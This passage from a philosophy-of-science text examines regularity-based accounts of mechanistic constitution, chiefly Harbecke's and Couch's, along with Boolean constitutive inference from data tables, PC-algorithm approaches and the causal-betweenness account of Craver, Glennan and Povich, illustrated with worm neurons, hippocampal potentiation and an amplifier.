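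The second clause makes no difference to the result here, but it would if D were a by-product. Suppose that A and B together sometimes set off D, and that nothing else does. D would then be a minimal sufficient condition for Ψ by itself, because it never occurs without A and B. But the list doesn't need D, because A and B occur whenever D does and sometimes without it, so the second clause keeps D out.

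But if A and B *always* set off D, the clause no longer helps. D then occurs exactly when A and B both do, so "D or (A and C)" is as good a list as the original, and the definition counts a by-product as a constituent. Only a case in which something stopped D while A and B still occurred would distinguish D from the combination of A and B. An account based on regularities needs the parts to vary enough to show which regularities depend on which.

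Part (a) of the third clause doesn't distinguish among the four activities, because they all lie inside the region. If each activity occupies its own corner of the region, then A and B, which the other clauses pick out, fill only two corners of the region in which Ψ occurs. Strictly, they fail part (b), so the definition gives Ψ no constituents. The worm's touch neurons also fail part (b) if the retreat occupies the whole worm, including the gut.

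One could shrink the region of Ψ to cover only the activities that matter, but D would then no longer lie inside it. Drawing the boundary would also require already knowing the constituents, which is the problem Kaiser and Krickel saw in using the mechanism's own boundary. Alternatively, one could use the idea that regions *host* activities. The whole region hosts an active A, much as a town hosts a factory that stands on one street, and it also hosts an active B. On that reading the regions of A and B do cover the region of Ψ, but this creates a problem for the direction of the relation, discussed below.

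The simplest repair is to keep (a) and drop (b). Kaiser (2018), in *Individuating Part-Whole Relations in the Biological World*, defines a biological part as, roughly, something that lies within the natural boundary of the whole and engages in a process that makes a necessary contribution to a minimally sufficient condition for something characteristic of the whole. Without (b), A, B and C are constituents and D is not, although D lies inside the region as fully as they do.

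### Couch's components

Couch (2011), in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*, stays closer to Mackie. He defines a relevant part, or "inus component", as an insufficient but nonredundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient mechanism that *realizes* some capacity. In his example, a structure with four parts has a capacity that needs only three of them. Those three parts and their organisation are the mechanism, and the fourth part is irrelevant. By this definition, the receptors in the retina are relevant parts in the eye's capacity to tell colours apart, but the waste products floating in the eye are not.

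Couch's definition has no clause about place and time, and relies on the notion of "realization" instead. He holds that a mechanism and its capacity are present at the same time, and that the mechanism guarantees the capacity in a stronger sense than a cause guarantees its effect. The hair is not a relevant part of the worm's retreat because it isn't part of the structure that realizes the worm's capacity. Overlap therefore matters in Couch's account too, through the notions of structure and realization, which he takes from other work instead of defining.

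Harbecke first defines constitution between types, then derives from it what constitutes what on a particular occasion. Couch instead starts with the particular occasion, because he has to deal with spare parts. If one of a person's two kidneys fails, the other can take over its share of filtering the blood, so it seems false that the first kidney is necessary for that filtering. Couch replies that "necessary" refers to what actually happened. On the occasion in question, the first kidney did this filtering and played an indispensable part in those events.

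The reply works when the backup is inactive. In the invented system, if A and B occur and C does not, then B is necessary on that occasion even though C could have replaced it. It is less clear what Couch should conclude when A, B and C all occur, since Ψ would still occur if B alone or C alone were removed. If the mechanism on that occasion is all three activities, B and C are both redundant. If it is A and B, then B is relevant and C is not, but nothing about the occasion favours that choice over A and C. One could answer that two mechanisms are at work, A with B and A with C, each sufficient for Ψ. Couch doesn't discuss the case. Harbecke's definition avoids the problem because B and C each belong to a minimal sufficient condition, regardless of which activities occur on a given occasion.

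The drawback of Harbecke's approach is that the general result doesn't settle which constituents belong in the explanation of a particular occurrence. C is a constituent of Ψ as a type, but a researcher explaining an occurrence of Ψ in which C was silent should leave C out.

### The reconstruction of spatial learning

Harbecke tests the definition on a standard neuroscience explanation of how rats learn their way around. By the 1960s, researchers knew that rats with a damaged hippocampus had trouble learning. In 1973, Bliss and Lømo reported that the rabbit hippocampus shows *long-term potentiation*, a lasting increase in how strongly one nerve cell responds to another after a burst of rapid stimulation. This seemed to be the kind of change that memory would need. Later work showed that it involves NMDA receptors on the hippocampus's pyramidal cells. Richard Morris and his colleagues then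 found that blocking these receptors impaired rats' spatial learning in a water maze, much as damage to the hippocampus does.

Chemists and physiologists can describe the process at a lower level. While a pyramidal cell is at rest, magnesium ions block the channels in its NMDA receptors. Strong stimulation drives the magnesium out, and calcium flows in and activates certain enzymes. These enzymes lead the cell to add receptors or make its existing ones more sensitive, and the change can last several hours.

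Harbecke names four types, from the phenomenon downwards:

- **I**: the development of spatial memory in the rat
- **H**: the generation of a spatial map in the hippocampus
- **G**: long-term potentiation in the hippocampus's pyramidal cells
- **F**: NMDA receptors becoming active on the pyramidal cells of one area of the hippocampus, called CA1

He then represents the explanation as three claims joined by "and". The arrow means that what stands on the left meets the three clauses of the definition with respect to what stands on the right:

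(F and X₁) or Y₁ → G

(G and X₂) or Y₂ → H

(H and X₃) or Y₃ → I

Each X stands for whatever else has to accompany the named activity, and each Y for all the alternative ways to get the same result. The first line means that receptor activation, together with certain other things, guarantees potentiation in the same place at the same time, and that there may be other ways to get potentiation. Harbecke thinks this is essentially what neuroscientists mean when they write that one process "underlies" or "gives rise to" another.

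Accepting the formulas commits a researcher to little at first, because nobody has to know what the Xs and Ys contain. Harbecke sees this as realistic, since theories in neuroscience usually develop piece by piece. Suppose further experiments show that two more activities, F₁ and F₂, perhaps involving other receptors, must accompany F. The first line becomes "(F and F₁ and F₂ and whatever remains of X₁) or Y₁ → G". If nothing remains of X₁, then F, F₁ and F₂ together are a complete minimal sufficient condition.

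If researchers complete their work and find no other route to potentiation, Y₁ is empty, and potentiation occurs exactly when F, F₁ and F₂ do, and in the same regions. Harbecke concludes that potentiation would then be nothing over and above those three activities, so neuroscience would have reduced it to them. If there is another route, the identity fails. He cites Grover and Teyler's 1992 finding that some potentiation in a different area, CA3, does not involve NMDA receptors. Y₁ is therefore not empty, and potentiation stays distinct from any one of its mechanisms.

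However, this result depends on how broadly one describes G. The finding about CA3 is relevant because G covers pyramidal cells throughout the hippocampus. When Harbecke first describes the case, he lists only the potentiation of cells in CA1, and a different mechanism in CA3 would prove nothing about that narrower phenomenon. One can use the definition to tell whether a phenomenon reduces to its mechanism only after deciding how many cases the phenomenon includes.

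### Whether the relation is really non-causal

The first two clauses would closely match how regularity theorists since Mackie have defined a cause if "causes" replaced "constitutes". Baumgartner and Casini suspect, in an undeveloped footnote, that an account so similar to one of causation does not define a distinctly non-causal relation. If they are right, the account would fail at half of what Craver set out to do.

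The hair that touches the worm satisfies the first two clauses, as the ALML neuron does, but the third excludes it as a constituent.

Harbecke considers that enough, because a constituent overlaps its phenomenon and a cause does not overlap its effect.

Baumgartner and Casini cannot reasonably dismiss the appeal to overlap, since their own No De-Coupling theory includes a parthood condition. They think overlap gives some support to the view that constitution is not causal, but not conclusive support, because few theories of causation explicitly forbid a cause to overlap its effect. Bert Leuridan, for example, accepts causes that overlap their effects. Baumgartner and Casini also have a second argument for the view. Theories of causation usually define a cause by the existence of something, such as a possible intervention that makes a difference, whereas the No De-Coupling theory defines a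 constituent by the *non*-existence of any cause that changes the phenomenon without also changing one of its constituents. Harbecke cannot use this argument, because his first clause, like those theories of causation, requires something to exist, namely a minimal sufficient condition that contains Φ.

A difference in logical form may not prove much. Baumgartner and Casini acknowledge that causal *irrelevance* is also usually defined by the absence of suitable interventions, and that their constituents are a special case of causal irrelevance. So the form doesn't by itself show that constitution is a kind of dependence. Their footnote does show that, in Harbecke's account, minimal sufficiency separates what matters from what doesn't, while overlap separates constituents from causes. A philosopher who thinks, as Craver does, that overlapping things cannot be cause and effect can accept Harbecke's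 relation as non-causal, but one who shares Kistler's doubts about whether a mechanism's "parts" are parts in the relevant sense has no reason to accept it as non-causal.

A related objection is that the notion of constitution is unnecessary. Phenomena last for some time, so perhaps researchers need only find out how the parts cause, and are caused by, successive slices of the phenomenon, much as in Krickel's account of the swimming mouse. Harbecke replied in 2018 that the phenomena of cognitive science rarely meet the conditions under which methods for finding causes could do this. His reply concerns current research and leaves open whether constitution would still be needed if the slices were available.

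### Whether the relation runs from part to whole

Biologists explain the worm's retreat by its neurons and not the other way round, but the logic of necessary and sufficient conditions doesn't supply that direction. If A is necessary for Ψ, then Ψ is sufficient for A. In the invented system, A belongs to both minimal sufficient conditions of Ψ, so Ψ never occurs without A. Ψ is therefore a minimal sufficient condition of A, and by the first clause alone it would be a candidate constituent of A, which is one of its own parts.

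Couch accepts some of this. He notes that Mackie's relation between causes and effects is symmetrical, and concludes that relevance between parts and capacities is symmetrical too, as it is in Craver's test. Realization, by contrast, can have a direction, since the mechanism realizes the capacity but the capacity need not realize the mechanism. But Couch's definition of relevance presupposes realization, so the direction comes from a notion he has not analysed.

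Harbecke can use size to give the relation between a single activity A and Ψ a direction. A occupies a smaller region than Ψ, so Ψ is not part of A, and part (a) of the third clause fails when the relation is reversed. But this works only if A's region is just big enough for A. If the whole region counts as hosting A, which was one way to rescue part (b), then A's region is as large as Ψ's and we can't tell from size which is the part. Under the full definition, therefore, tight regions give the relation a direction but leave Ψ without constituents whenever the region contains something idle. Loose regions let Ψ have constituents in those cases, but the relation loses its direction. Dropping part (b) allows one to keep the tight regions, but it means giving up Harbecke's test for reduction.

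A complete mechanism is meant to be the same size as its phenomenon, so size cannot determine which one constitutes the other. Harbecke relies instead on the fact that a phenomenon can have alternative minimal sufficient conditions. A and B together guarantee Ψ, but Ψ doesn't guarantee A and B, because C may have taken the place of B. The pair therefore constitutes Ψ, and not the other way around. He bases his account of levels on this asymmetry. A phenomenon with more than one minimal sufficient condition belongs to a higher level than the activities in those conditions, so potentiation is at a higher level than the activation of NMDA receptors.

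If C did not exist, Ψ would guarantee A and B, just as A and B guarantee Ψ, so each side would constitute the other. Harbecke infers that the two sides would then be one type under two descriptions, at a single level. Constitution would have no direction in this case, but on his view it would not need one, because there would not be two things to relate.

This is consistent, but it makes the direction of an explanation depend on remote facts. If every animal that retreats from a touch used the same arrangement of neurons, the retreat and the neural activity would be identical, and neither would explain the other. If a biologist then discovered a jellyfish that retreats using a different arrangement, the neural activity would start to explain the worm's retreat, although nothing about the worm had changed. Harbecke could answer that each neuron's activity would still be a smaller part of the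 whole, so the direction of explanation would stay the same for each neuron, but this answer again requires the tight regions.

### Mechanisms that usually fail

Both definitions require some set of activities to guarantee the phenomenon, but many biological mechanisms do not seem to provide such a guarantee. Krickel's *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation* discusses neurotransmitter release. A signal reaches the end of a nerve fibre, calcium channels open and calcium flows in. Small sacs of transmitter then fuse with the cell's membrane and empty into the gap between that cell and the next. This mechanism fails more often than it succeeds. James Bogen, whose argument Krickel takes up, called it an "article of faith" to suppose that some hidden factor accounts for every failure. If he is right and no set of activities is strictly sufficient, there are no minimal sufficient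 conditions, and the phenomenon has no constituents under Harbecke's first clause.

Couch acknowledges in a footnote that his account inherits Mackie's determinism, so that a full description of a mechanism logically entails the phenomenon. Harbecke defends determinism. He argued in 2018 that cognitive scientists expect a cognitive phenomenon to be inevitably present once its mechanism is in place, and he counted this as a reason to prefer his theory to probabilistic ones.

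The best case for that position distinguishes whether one step causes the next from whether the cell releases its transmitter once every step has happened. Chance affects only the first. When a signal arrives and no transmitter comes out, some step did not happen. Perhaps the channels stayed shut, or no sac fused with the membrane. But if every step has happened, the sacs have fused and emptied, which means the cell has released its transmitter. The complete set of activities could therefore be sufficient, even though the early ones often occur without the later ones.

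But this defence works only for some choices of phenomenon. If Ψ is just the release, then the fusing and emptying of the sacs are sufficient for it, and the calcium becomes redundant, although it is central to the explanation. The calcium is needed only if Ψ is the whole process from the arrival of the signal to the release, since that process would be incomplete if no calcium flowed in. Krickel treats the release as an effect of the mechanism, which fits taking Ψ to be the release alone.

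Her own response is to give up strict regularity. She rejects the proposal that a type of mechanism explains a type of phenomenon only if *every* instance of the one causes or constitutes an instance of the other. Holly Andersen had already suggested a weaker requirement, by which an unreliable mechanism is still regular if researchers can identify what interfered when it failed, or if it succeeds at a steady rate. Krickel objects that some mechanisms meet neither condition, and that Andersen does not explain why regularity should make an explanation true. On Krickel's account, a general mechanistic explanation is true if and only if at least one of two comparisons holds:

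- **Comparative regularity**: the mechanism brings about this phenomenon more often than it brings about any other.
- **Comparative reverse regularity**: this mechanism brings about the phenomenon more often than any other mechanism or causal sequence does.

Suppose a signal arrives 100 times and the cell releases transmitter in response 20 times. Over the same period, it releases transmitter 5 more times by some other route. The mechanism fails four times out of five, but it accounts for 20 of the 25 releases, so the second comparison holds and the explanation is true.

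This helps with whole mechanisms but not with deciding which parts belong to them. Krickel assumes that we already understand what it is for a particular mechanism to constitute a particular phenomenon, and asks when we may generalise. Her comparisons do not show whether an idle part that is present on every run belongs to the mechanism. Regularity theorists who want to allow for chance would need a weaker version of minimal sufficiency.

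Wesley Salmon's older *statistical relevance* approach, which Krickel mentions as an account of single events, suggests what a probabilistic standard might look like. It says an explanation should cite all and only the factors that change the probability of what it explains. Suppose that in the invented system A and B together produce Ψ only 30 per cent of the time, that A alone never does, and that D makes no difference to these figures. No set drawn from A, B and D is sufficient, so Harbecke's definition finds no constituents among them. But removing B from the pair lowers the probability of Ψ from 0.3 to zero, while removing D from a larger set does not lower it. One could therefore count an activity as a constituent if it lies within the phenomenon and belongs to a set from which no member can be removed without lowering the probability of Ψ. This weaker standard also admits more by-products.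 An activity that A and B set off only on some occasions may raise the probability of Ψ simply because it is a sign that both have occurred, and it can no longer be excluded by removing it from a list of sufficient conditions.

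## Inferring constituents from observed combinations of activities

Researchers rarely know beforehand which sets of activities are minimally sufficient for a phenomenon. They usually have a record of cases showing which parts were active and whether the phenomenon occurred. Harbecke developed *constitutive inference*, a method for using such a record to identify the constituents that his regularity definition describes. He restates the method and defends it against several critics in *Two challenges for a boolean approach to constitutive inference* (2018). The method is based on John Stuart Mill's *method of difference*, which compares two situations that are alike in every respect but one and attributes any difference in the outcome to that respect.

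### The procedure and its premises

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the phenomenon Ψ and the types of activity to test.
2. Record, for every combination of those activities, whether Ψ occurs.
3. Take each combination in which Ψ occurs and remove its members one at a time. If what remains never occurs without Ψ, the removed member was redundant. When nothing more can go, the remainder is a minimal sufficient condition.
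4. Join these conditions with "or", and remove any entry that the list can do without.

The activities still on the list are constituents, provided that they also lie within the phenomenon.

Harbecke makes three assumptions. The first is that a complete mechanism guarantees its phenomenon, and that the phenomenon never occurs without one. The second is that the cases are *homogeneous*, meaning that they don't differ in anything else that matters to the phenomenon. The third is that a regularity of the right form exists, although its contents may be unknown at the start.

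The method's riskiest assumption is homogeneity. When an experimenter silences a worm's touch neuron and the worm stops retreating, the experimenter can't conclude anything about the neuron if the worm was also short of oxygen. Oxygen that is present in every case doesn't distort the result, but it isn't listed in the table, so the result holds only for cases with oxygen. The X in Harbecke's formulas allows for such unlisted conditions. He concedes that nobody can check every possible disturbance, but calls this a practical problem for researchers because the method gives no false result when its assumptions hold.

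The simplest test varies a single factor. Harbecke illustrates it with an experiment in which Domes and colleagues (2007) gave people either the hormone oxytocin or a placebo through the nose, 45 minutes before scanning their brains. In his table, a certain activation of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, occurs in the oxytocin group but not in the placebo group. He infers that oxytocin partly constitutes the activation.

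He acknowledges that the original data were statistical and that he has simplified them to yes and no. But the experiment's report is titled *Oxytocin attenuates amygdala responses to emotional faces regardless of valence*, which suggests that the hormone weakened the response. If so, the table should list oxytocin as part of a condition for a *reduced* response. The test's logic would be the same, but the example is weak evidence that neuroscientists already reason this way.

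### Sixteen combinations

With *n* activities there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the invented system with four parts has 16. Ψ occurs when A occurs together with B, C or both. D has no effect on Ψ. In the table, 1 means that an activity or the phenomenon occurs, and 0 means that it does not.

| Row | A | B | C | D | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
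| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ψ occurs in the first six rows. Row 3 contains A, B and D but not C. Ψ still occurs when D is removed (row 4) or C is added (row 1), so D and the absence of C are redundant. Ψ does not occur when B is removed (row 7) or A is removed (row 11), so row 3 reduces to {A, B}. Row 5 reduces to {A, C} in the same way, and the other four rows yield one or both of these pairs.

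The last step removes nothing here. Only {A, B} accounts for row 4 and only {A, C} accounts for row 6, so both stay on the list. The same step would remove D in the earlier variant of the system, in which A and B sometimes set off D as a by-product.

### Eight combinations

Now suppose that D occurs exactly when A does. Half the rows disappear:

| Row | A | B | C | D | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
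| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ψ occurs in three of the remaining eight. If one starts with row 3 and removes D, {A, B} remains as before. But one can equally well remove A and keep {D, B}, because rows 9 and 11, which showed that B and D are not enough without A, are gone. {D, C} passes for the same reason. There are now four minimal sufficient conditions, and four lists fit the data perfectly:

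- (A and B) or (A and C)
- (D and B) or (D and C)
- (A and B) or (D and C)
- (D and B) or (A and C)

D is on three of them, although it does nothing. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not help, since A and D would occur together in all of them. The method needs *complete variation*, meaning that every combination of the tested activities occurs at least once.

This requirement is hard for a mechanism to meet, because its parts usually affect one another. The worm's touch neurons make its motor neurons fire, so in ordinary cases there is no row in which the motor neurons fire and the touch neurons don't. An experimenter could create one by silencing the touch neurons and stimulating the motor neurons directly. But Harbecke, using an abstract causal chain, points out that such a repair defeats the purpose, because it adds a second intervention, which breaks homogeneity. And if the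 experimenter detects the retreat by the backward movement, the worm appears to retreat as usual, so the touch neurons look irrelevant.

### Mechanism slices and independent instantiability

Harbecke avoids this problem by not testing a cause and its effects in the same table. He calls a set of a mechanism's activities a *mechanism slice* if none is a causal descendant of another, and he relied on this notion in *Constitutive Inference and the Problem of a Complete Variation of Factors* (2018). In *Two challenges* he adds a requirement of *independent instantiability*, which applies the same condition to any set of types, whether or not they belong to the mechanism, so a researcher can use it before knowing what the mechanism contains.

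The researcher finds the largest sets that meet the requirement, tests each separately and pools the results. For the worm, the touch neurons could go in one table and the motor neurons in another. In Harbecke's worked example, seven activities with various causal links yield five such sets, and all seven are constituents. The seven together are not a minimal sufficient condition, because each of the five sets is already sufficient given its background.

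This fits poorly with part (b) of the third clause of his definition, which requires constituents to fill the region of the phenomenon. The touch neurons fire early in the retreat, so a slice containing only their firing does not last as long as the retreat. This gives anyone who uses slices a further reason to drop part (b).

Whether slices solve the problem of D depends on why D always accompanies A. If A causes D, the two belong in separate tables. The table for A, B and C gives the right answer, but the table for B, C and D, filled in from the same observations, gives {D, B} and {D, C}, so D still passes the test. If A and D instead have a common cause, neither is a descendant of the other, so they meet Harbecke's requirement and may share a table. That table still has only eight rows, however. The imagined neuron connected only to the worm's egg-laying muscles is a case of this kind.

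Harbecke deals with shared causes in a footnote, where he assumes that the experimenter changes each activity directly and leaves its causes alone. An experimenter who silences only the egg-laying neuron will still see the worm retreat, which rules out D. Harbecke's claim that the method excludes causal dead ends, meaning side effects that contribute nothing to the phenomenon, needs the same assumption. Experimenters can therefore rule out D if they can switch it on and off, but choosing the right columns doesn't rule it out if they can only observe.

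### Why a whole and its parts cannot vary freely

An experimenter can, at least in principle, separate two neurons that always fire together, but nobody can separate a whole from all its parts. Casini and Baumgartner's *Constitution and Causal Roles* uses the example of an amplifier with two transistors. Given a signal of 2 volts, the first transistor adds 2 volts and the second adds 12, so the amplifier adds 14. No experiment could make the transistors add 2 and 12 while the amplifier adds 10, because the amplifier's gain is the sum of theirs. Similarly, a table that treated Ψ as a fifth factor to vary alongside A, B, C and D would need 32 rows, and 16 of them would be impossible.

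This explains why Harbecke's method treats the phenomenon only as an outcome, and it gives the method some support. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020), in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, assume that every change in a phenomenon comes with a simultaneous change in at least one constituent on each lower level. So if an intervention changes the phenomenon and exactly one part on the level below, that part must be a constituent. They call such an intervention *horizontally surgical*. It is still fat-handed, but it has only one target on each level.

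Harbecke uses similar reasoning to answer the objection that fat-handed interventions make his method unreliable. If someone changes an irrelevant part and the phenomenon changes, some real constituent must also have changed, so the cases were not homogeneous. This defends the method in principle, but a researcher who doesn't notice the second change will still draw the wrong conclusion.

A data table can also include both a whole and its parts by accident. For example, a neuroscientist might list both the hippocampus's generation of a spatial map and the strengthening of synapses that helps to constitute it. In *Uncovering Constitutive-Mechanistic Models in the Cognitive and Biological Sciences*, Mierau, Harbecke and Schmidt tested two existing causal inference programs on such data, using an invented structure with three factors on one level and seven on the level below. Even after the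 researchers had entered the order of the levels, QCA returned 32 candidate formulas and CNA returned 160 candidate models. None was an adequate model of the mechanism, and many mixed factors from both levels in a single causal structure.

Mierau and colleagues' own program, mLCA, keeps causal links within levels and constitutive links between them, but the user must first assign each factor to a level. They argue that these assignments cannot be inferred from yes-or-no data. Even with the levels assigned, the program often returns more than one model, and the number of models grows quickly with the number of factors. They think any further choice among these models is partly pragmatic. If so, whether D counts as a constituent in the eight-row example, with its four lists, would depend partly on convenience.

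### Whether the method is redundant

To build the tables, a researcher must already know something about which activities cause which. Lorenzo Casini objected at a conference in 2017 that this makes constitutive inference redundant, and Gebharter has made a similar objection in print. If researchers knew every causal link among the activities, and knew which activities made a difference to the phenomenon's output, they could identify the constituents by picking out the ones that lie inside the phenomenon.

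Harbecke accepts this for cases where scientists have complete causal knowledge, but replies that they almost never do. His method requires them to know only that certain activities do not cause one another, and testing a single activity requires no causal knowledge. He also traces the problem to how scientists usually detect a phenomenon. Psychologists, for example, can observe the behaviour that results from a person's tendency to conform to a group, but not the tendency itself. He argues that if scientists could observe the phenomenon itself, constitutive inference would always be informative and would not need slices. Someone who could observe the worm's whole retreat, including its sensory stage, would not mistake the forced backward movement for a complete retreat.

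A critic can still object that a test that relies on the output is just a test for the output's causes. Harbecke answers that constituents may be too fine-grained to cause the output. On some theories of causation, a cause must be *proportional* to its effect, so the state of one ion channel might be too fine-grained to cause an animal's choice of route. He gives the same answer to the suggestion that researchers look for causes of successive stages of the phenomenon, and adds that they often cannot tell where one stage of a cognitive process ends.

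The appeal to proportionality changes what we call the result, but not the table or the reductions used to reach it. A philosopher who rejects proportionality can still say that the method finds causes of the output and then keeps the ones inside the phenomenon. Harbecke says only that proportionality *may* be a key criterion. He also admits that he has not supplied the theory of causation his method needs, and suggests borrowing one from other regularity theorists. His reply that researchers can use the method with partial causal knowledge is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what we call the result.

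### Gebharter's use of probabilities

In 2017 Gebharter proposed inferring constitution from probabilities using PC, an existing causal discovery algorithm. Glymour, Ramsey and Wang describe how PC works in *How PC Can Discover "Constitution"*. It starts by linking every pair of variables. It then deletes the link between any two that are statistically independent, either outright or once certain other variables are held fixed. Finally, it gives the remaining links a direction where it can.

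Gebharter observed that a phenomenon's constituents behave probabilistically like deterministic direct causes. He therefore runs the PC algorithm on the parts and the phenomenon together. Using known part-whole relations, he then classifies links between a part and its whole as constitutive and the others as causal.

If A, B, C and D vary independently, PC should link Ψ to A, B and C but not to D, in agreement with Harbecke's method. But if D always accompanies A, Harbecke's method wrongly accepts D along with A, while PC rejects both and so misses A. PC deletes the link from A to Ψ because A carries no further information about Ψ once D is fixed, and it deletes the link from D for the same reason.

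Casini and Baumgartner argue that PC has this kind of trouble wherever there is constitution. A complete set of constituents determines the phenomenon, so once PC conditions on that set, it finds the phenomenon independent of everything else, including its ordinary causes and effects. They tested PC on 1,000 simulated data sets from an amplifier, each with 10,000 observations. On average, 16.4 per cent of the links in its output were false, compared with 1.5 per cent when they added random noise to the relation between the transistors and the overall gain. PC identified the first transistor as a constituent in 51 per cent of the trials and the second in only 26 per cent.

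The figure of 16.4 per cent depends on Gebharter's view, which few others share, that higher-level phenomena have no causes or effects. If the amplifier's gain can have causes or effects, the figure falls to 2.9 per cent. Casini and Baumgartner attribute this to a kind of luck, because PC's statistical tests had failed to detect independencies that were in the data.

Glymour and colleagues reply with a proof that PC does find constituents if the whole is present exactly when all its constituents are, the constituents are sufficiently independent of one another, and there are no unmeasured common causes or biases in the sample. In a simulation with five independent constituents and 1,000 cases, PC found all five. They concede that such data would hardly need a statistical search, because the answer follows almost directly from a description of the data.

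## Comparing the accounts on the same hard cases

Every method for finding constituents in data relies on a definition of a constituent, and Harbecke's definition is only one of those in use. Two others appeared after Craver's original test ran into trouble. Constituents lie causally between the start and end of a phenomenon on the first definition, and are parts that no cause of the phenomenon can bypass on the second. The two definitions classify a part of a bicycle in opposite ways, and comparing them with the older accounts on a few such cases shows what counts as a constituent under each.

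### Constituents as causal intermediaries

Baumgartner and Gebharter objected to mutual manipulability on the grounds that nobody can intervene surgically on a whole with respect to its parts. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that experimenters don't need to. They treat the phenomenon as a process from an input (the tap on the worm's head) to an output (the backward movement). An experimenter who "manipulates the whole" taps the head, and one who "observes the whole" watches for the movement. The tap is an ordinary cause of the touch neurons' firing, and the movement is an ordinary effect. Neither overlaps the firing, so the objection no longer applies.

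On this view constitutive relevance is *causal betweenness*. A part's activity is a constituent if the input helps to produce it and it helps to produce the output. Craver and colleagues distinguish this claim about what constitution is from the question of how to test for it. Their test, which they call *matched interlevel experiments*, consists of three experiments and a condition that links them:

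- **Inhibition.** The experimenter supplies the input while preventing or inhibiting Φ, and the output changes or fails to occur.
- **Stimulation.** The experimenter stimulates Φ directly, and the output occurs.
- **Activation.** The experimenter supplies the input and detects the output, and Φ occurs as well.
- **Matching.** The activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as the activity in the third, and its values fall in an overlapping range.

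The matching condition is meant to keep experimenters from treating two different activities as the same. Suppose tapping a worm's head makes a certain neuron fire in oscillating bursts. An experimenter then forces the neuron to fire steadily at 80 pulses a second, and the worm turns. Someone who described both as "activating the neuron" might conclude that the bursts help to make the worm turn, although nobody has tested the bursts. Activities can also differ in degree. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster but never kills it, whereas firing much faster still can kill it. Craver and colleagues admit that they can't yet define in general when two activities match.

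The new account doesn't require a constituent to lie inside a system, so it can cover phenomena such as the erosion of a riverbank, which have no obvious system to contain them. In the retina, it counts starburst cells as part of the ganglion cell's mechanism because they lie causally between the moving image and the ganglion cell's response. The containment requirement had excluded them. Objects outside the body can also be constituents. According to Baumgartner and Casini, one philosopher has used the new test to argue that a wearable holographic device is a constituent of its wearer's reasoning about the structure of proteins.

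Without a boundary, however, the choice of input has to separate constituents from earlier causes. Because the process starts with the touch, the hair that touches the worm is not a constituent. If a researcher instead defined the process as starting when the experimenter picks up the hair, the hair's movement would lie between input and output and so count as a constituent of the retreat.

Kistler objects that the account removes the levels from a mechanism. A neuron's firing has its own input and output, so one can replace it with a chain of ion channels opening, and each opening with a chain of smaller events. Eventually only one long chain of the smallest events is left, and "neuron" is just a label for a stretch of it. He concludes that, on this account, there are really no mechanisms. That seems too strong, since a stretch of a chain may be as real as its links. But he is right that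 causal betweenness alone doesn't show which channels belong to which neuron. In his method, researchers intervene and measure at a chosen level, with a hair for the whole worm and an electrode for a single neuron. They then use the location and timing of the activities to work out which are parts of which, so his method still relies on spatial overlap.

### Three readings of "between"

Baumgartner and Casini have two general complaints about the new account. First, it turns constitutive explanation into a kind of causal explanation. The phenomenon is now the relation between input and output. Tapping the worm changes the input, and the backward movement is the output, but neither is a change in the relation between them. Changing that relation would mean something like rewiring the worm's nervous system, which none of the experiments does. Second, passing the experiments is sufficient for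 being a constituent but not necessary, so failing them doesn't show that an activity isn't a constituent. A researcher therefore can't use them to exclude the rise in blood flow from the explanation of a mental task, although excluding such by-products was one reason for having a theory of constitution.

Craver and colleagues accept that their test gives only a sufficient condition, and say the same of Craver's 2007 test. The first complaint may not trouble them either, because they identify the phenomenon with the causal process from input to output. The more serious criticism is that "between" has at least three possible meanings, none of which fits the experiments.

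On the simplest reading, Φ is between the input and the output if a path of causal arrows runs from one to the other through Φ. The experiments establish this. Activation shows that the input affects Φ, and either inhibition or stimulation shows that Φ affects the output. One of those two experiments is therefore redundant, and so is matching.

A path of arrows does not guarantee that influence travels the whole way along it. Baumgartner and Casini borrow an example in which the drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain threshold makes hair grow. If the drug can't lower testosterone that far, there are arrows from drug to hormone and from hormone to hair, but no dose will grow hair by this route. So perhaps "between" requires a process in which a particular value of the input produces a particular value of Φ, which then produces the output. This reading suits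 Craver and colleagues, who think that causation involves productive processes, and it gives the matching condition a purpose.

But on this reading the experiments are not sufficient. Baumgartner and Casini show this with an invented system in which the input has two routes to the output, one through Φ and one through another part, Ω. Ω is on exactly when the input is on. A background condition, Δ, can take three values, and the system behaves differently under each:

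| Value of Δ | Φ is on | The output occurs | Experiment that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₁ | Always, unless inhibited | When Φ and Ω are both on | Inhibition |
| δ₂ | Only when stimulated | When Φ is on | Stimulation |
| δ₃ | When the input is on | When Ω is on | Activation |

Suppose an experimenter happens to inhibit Φ under δ₁, stimulate it under δ₂ and record it under δ₃. All three experiments succeed, and the values match because Φ is either on or off. Yet the input affects the output only through Ω, never through Φ. Under δ₁ and δ₂ the input makes no difference to Φ, and under δ₃ Φ makes no difference to the output.

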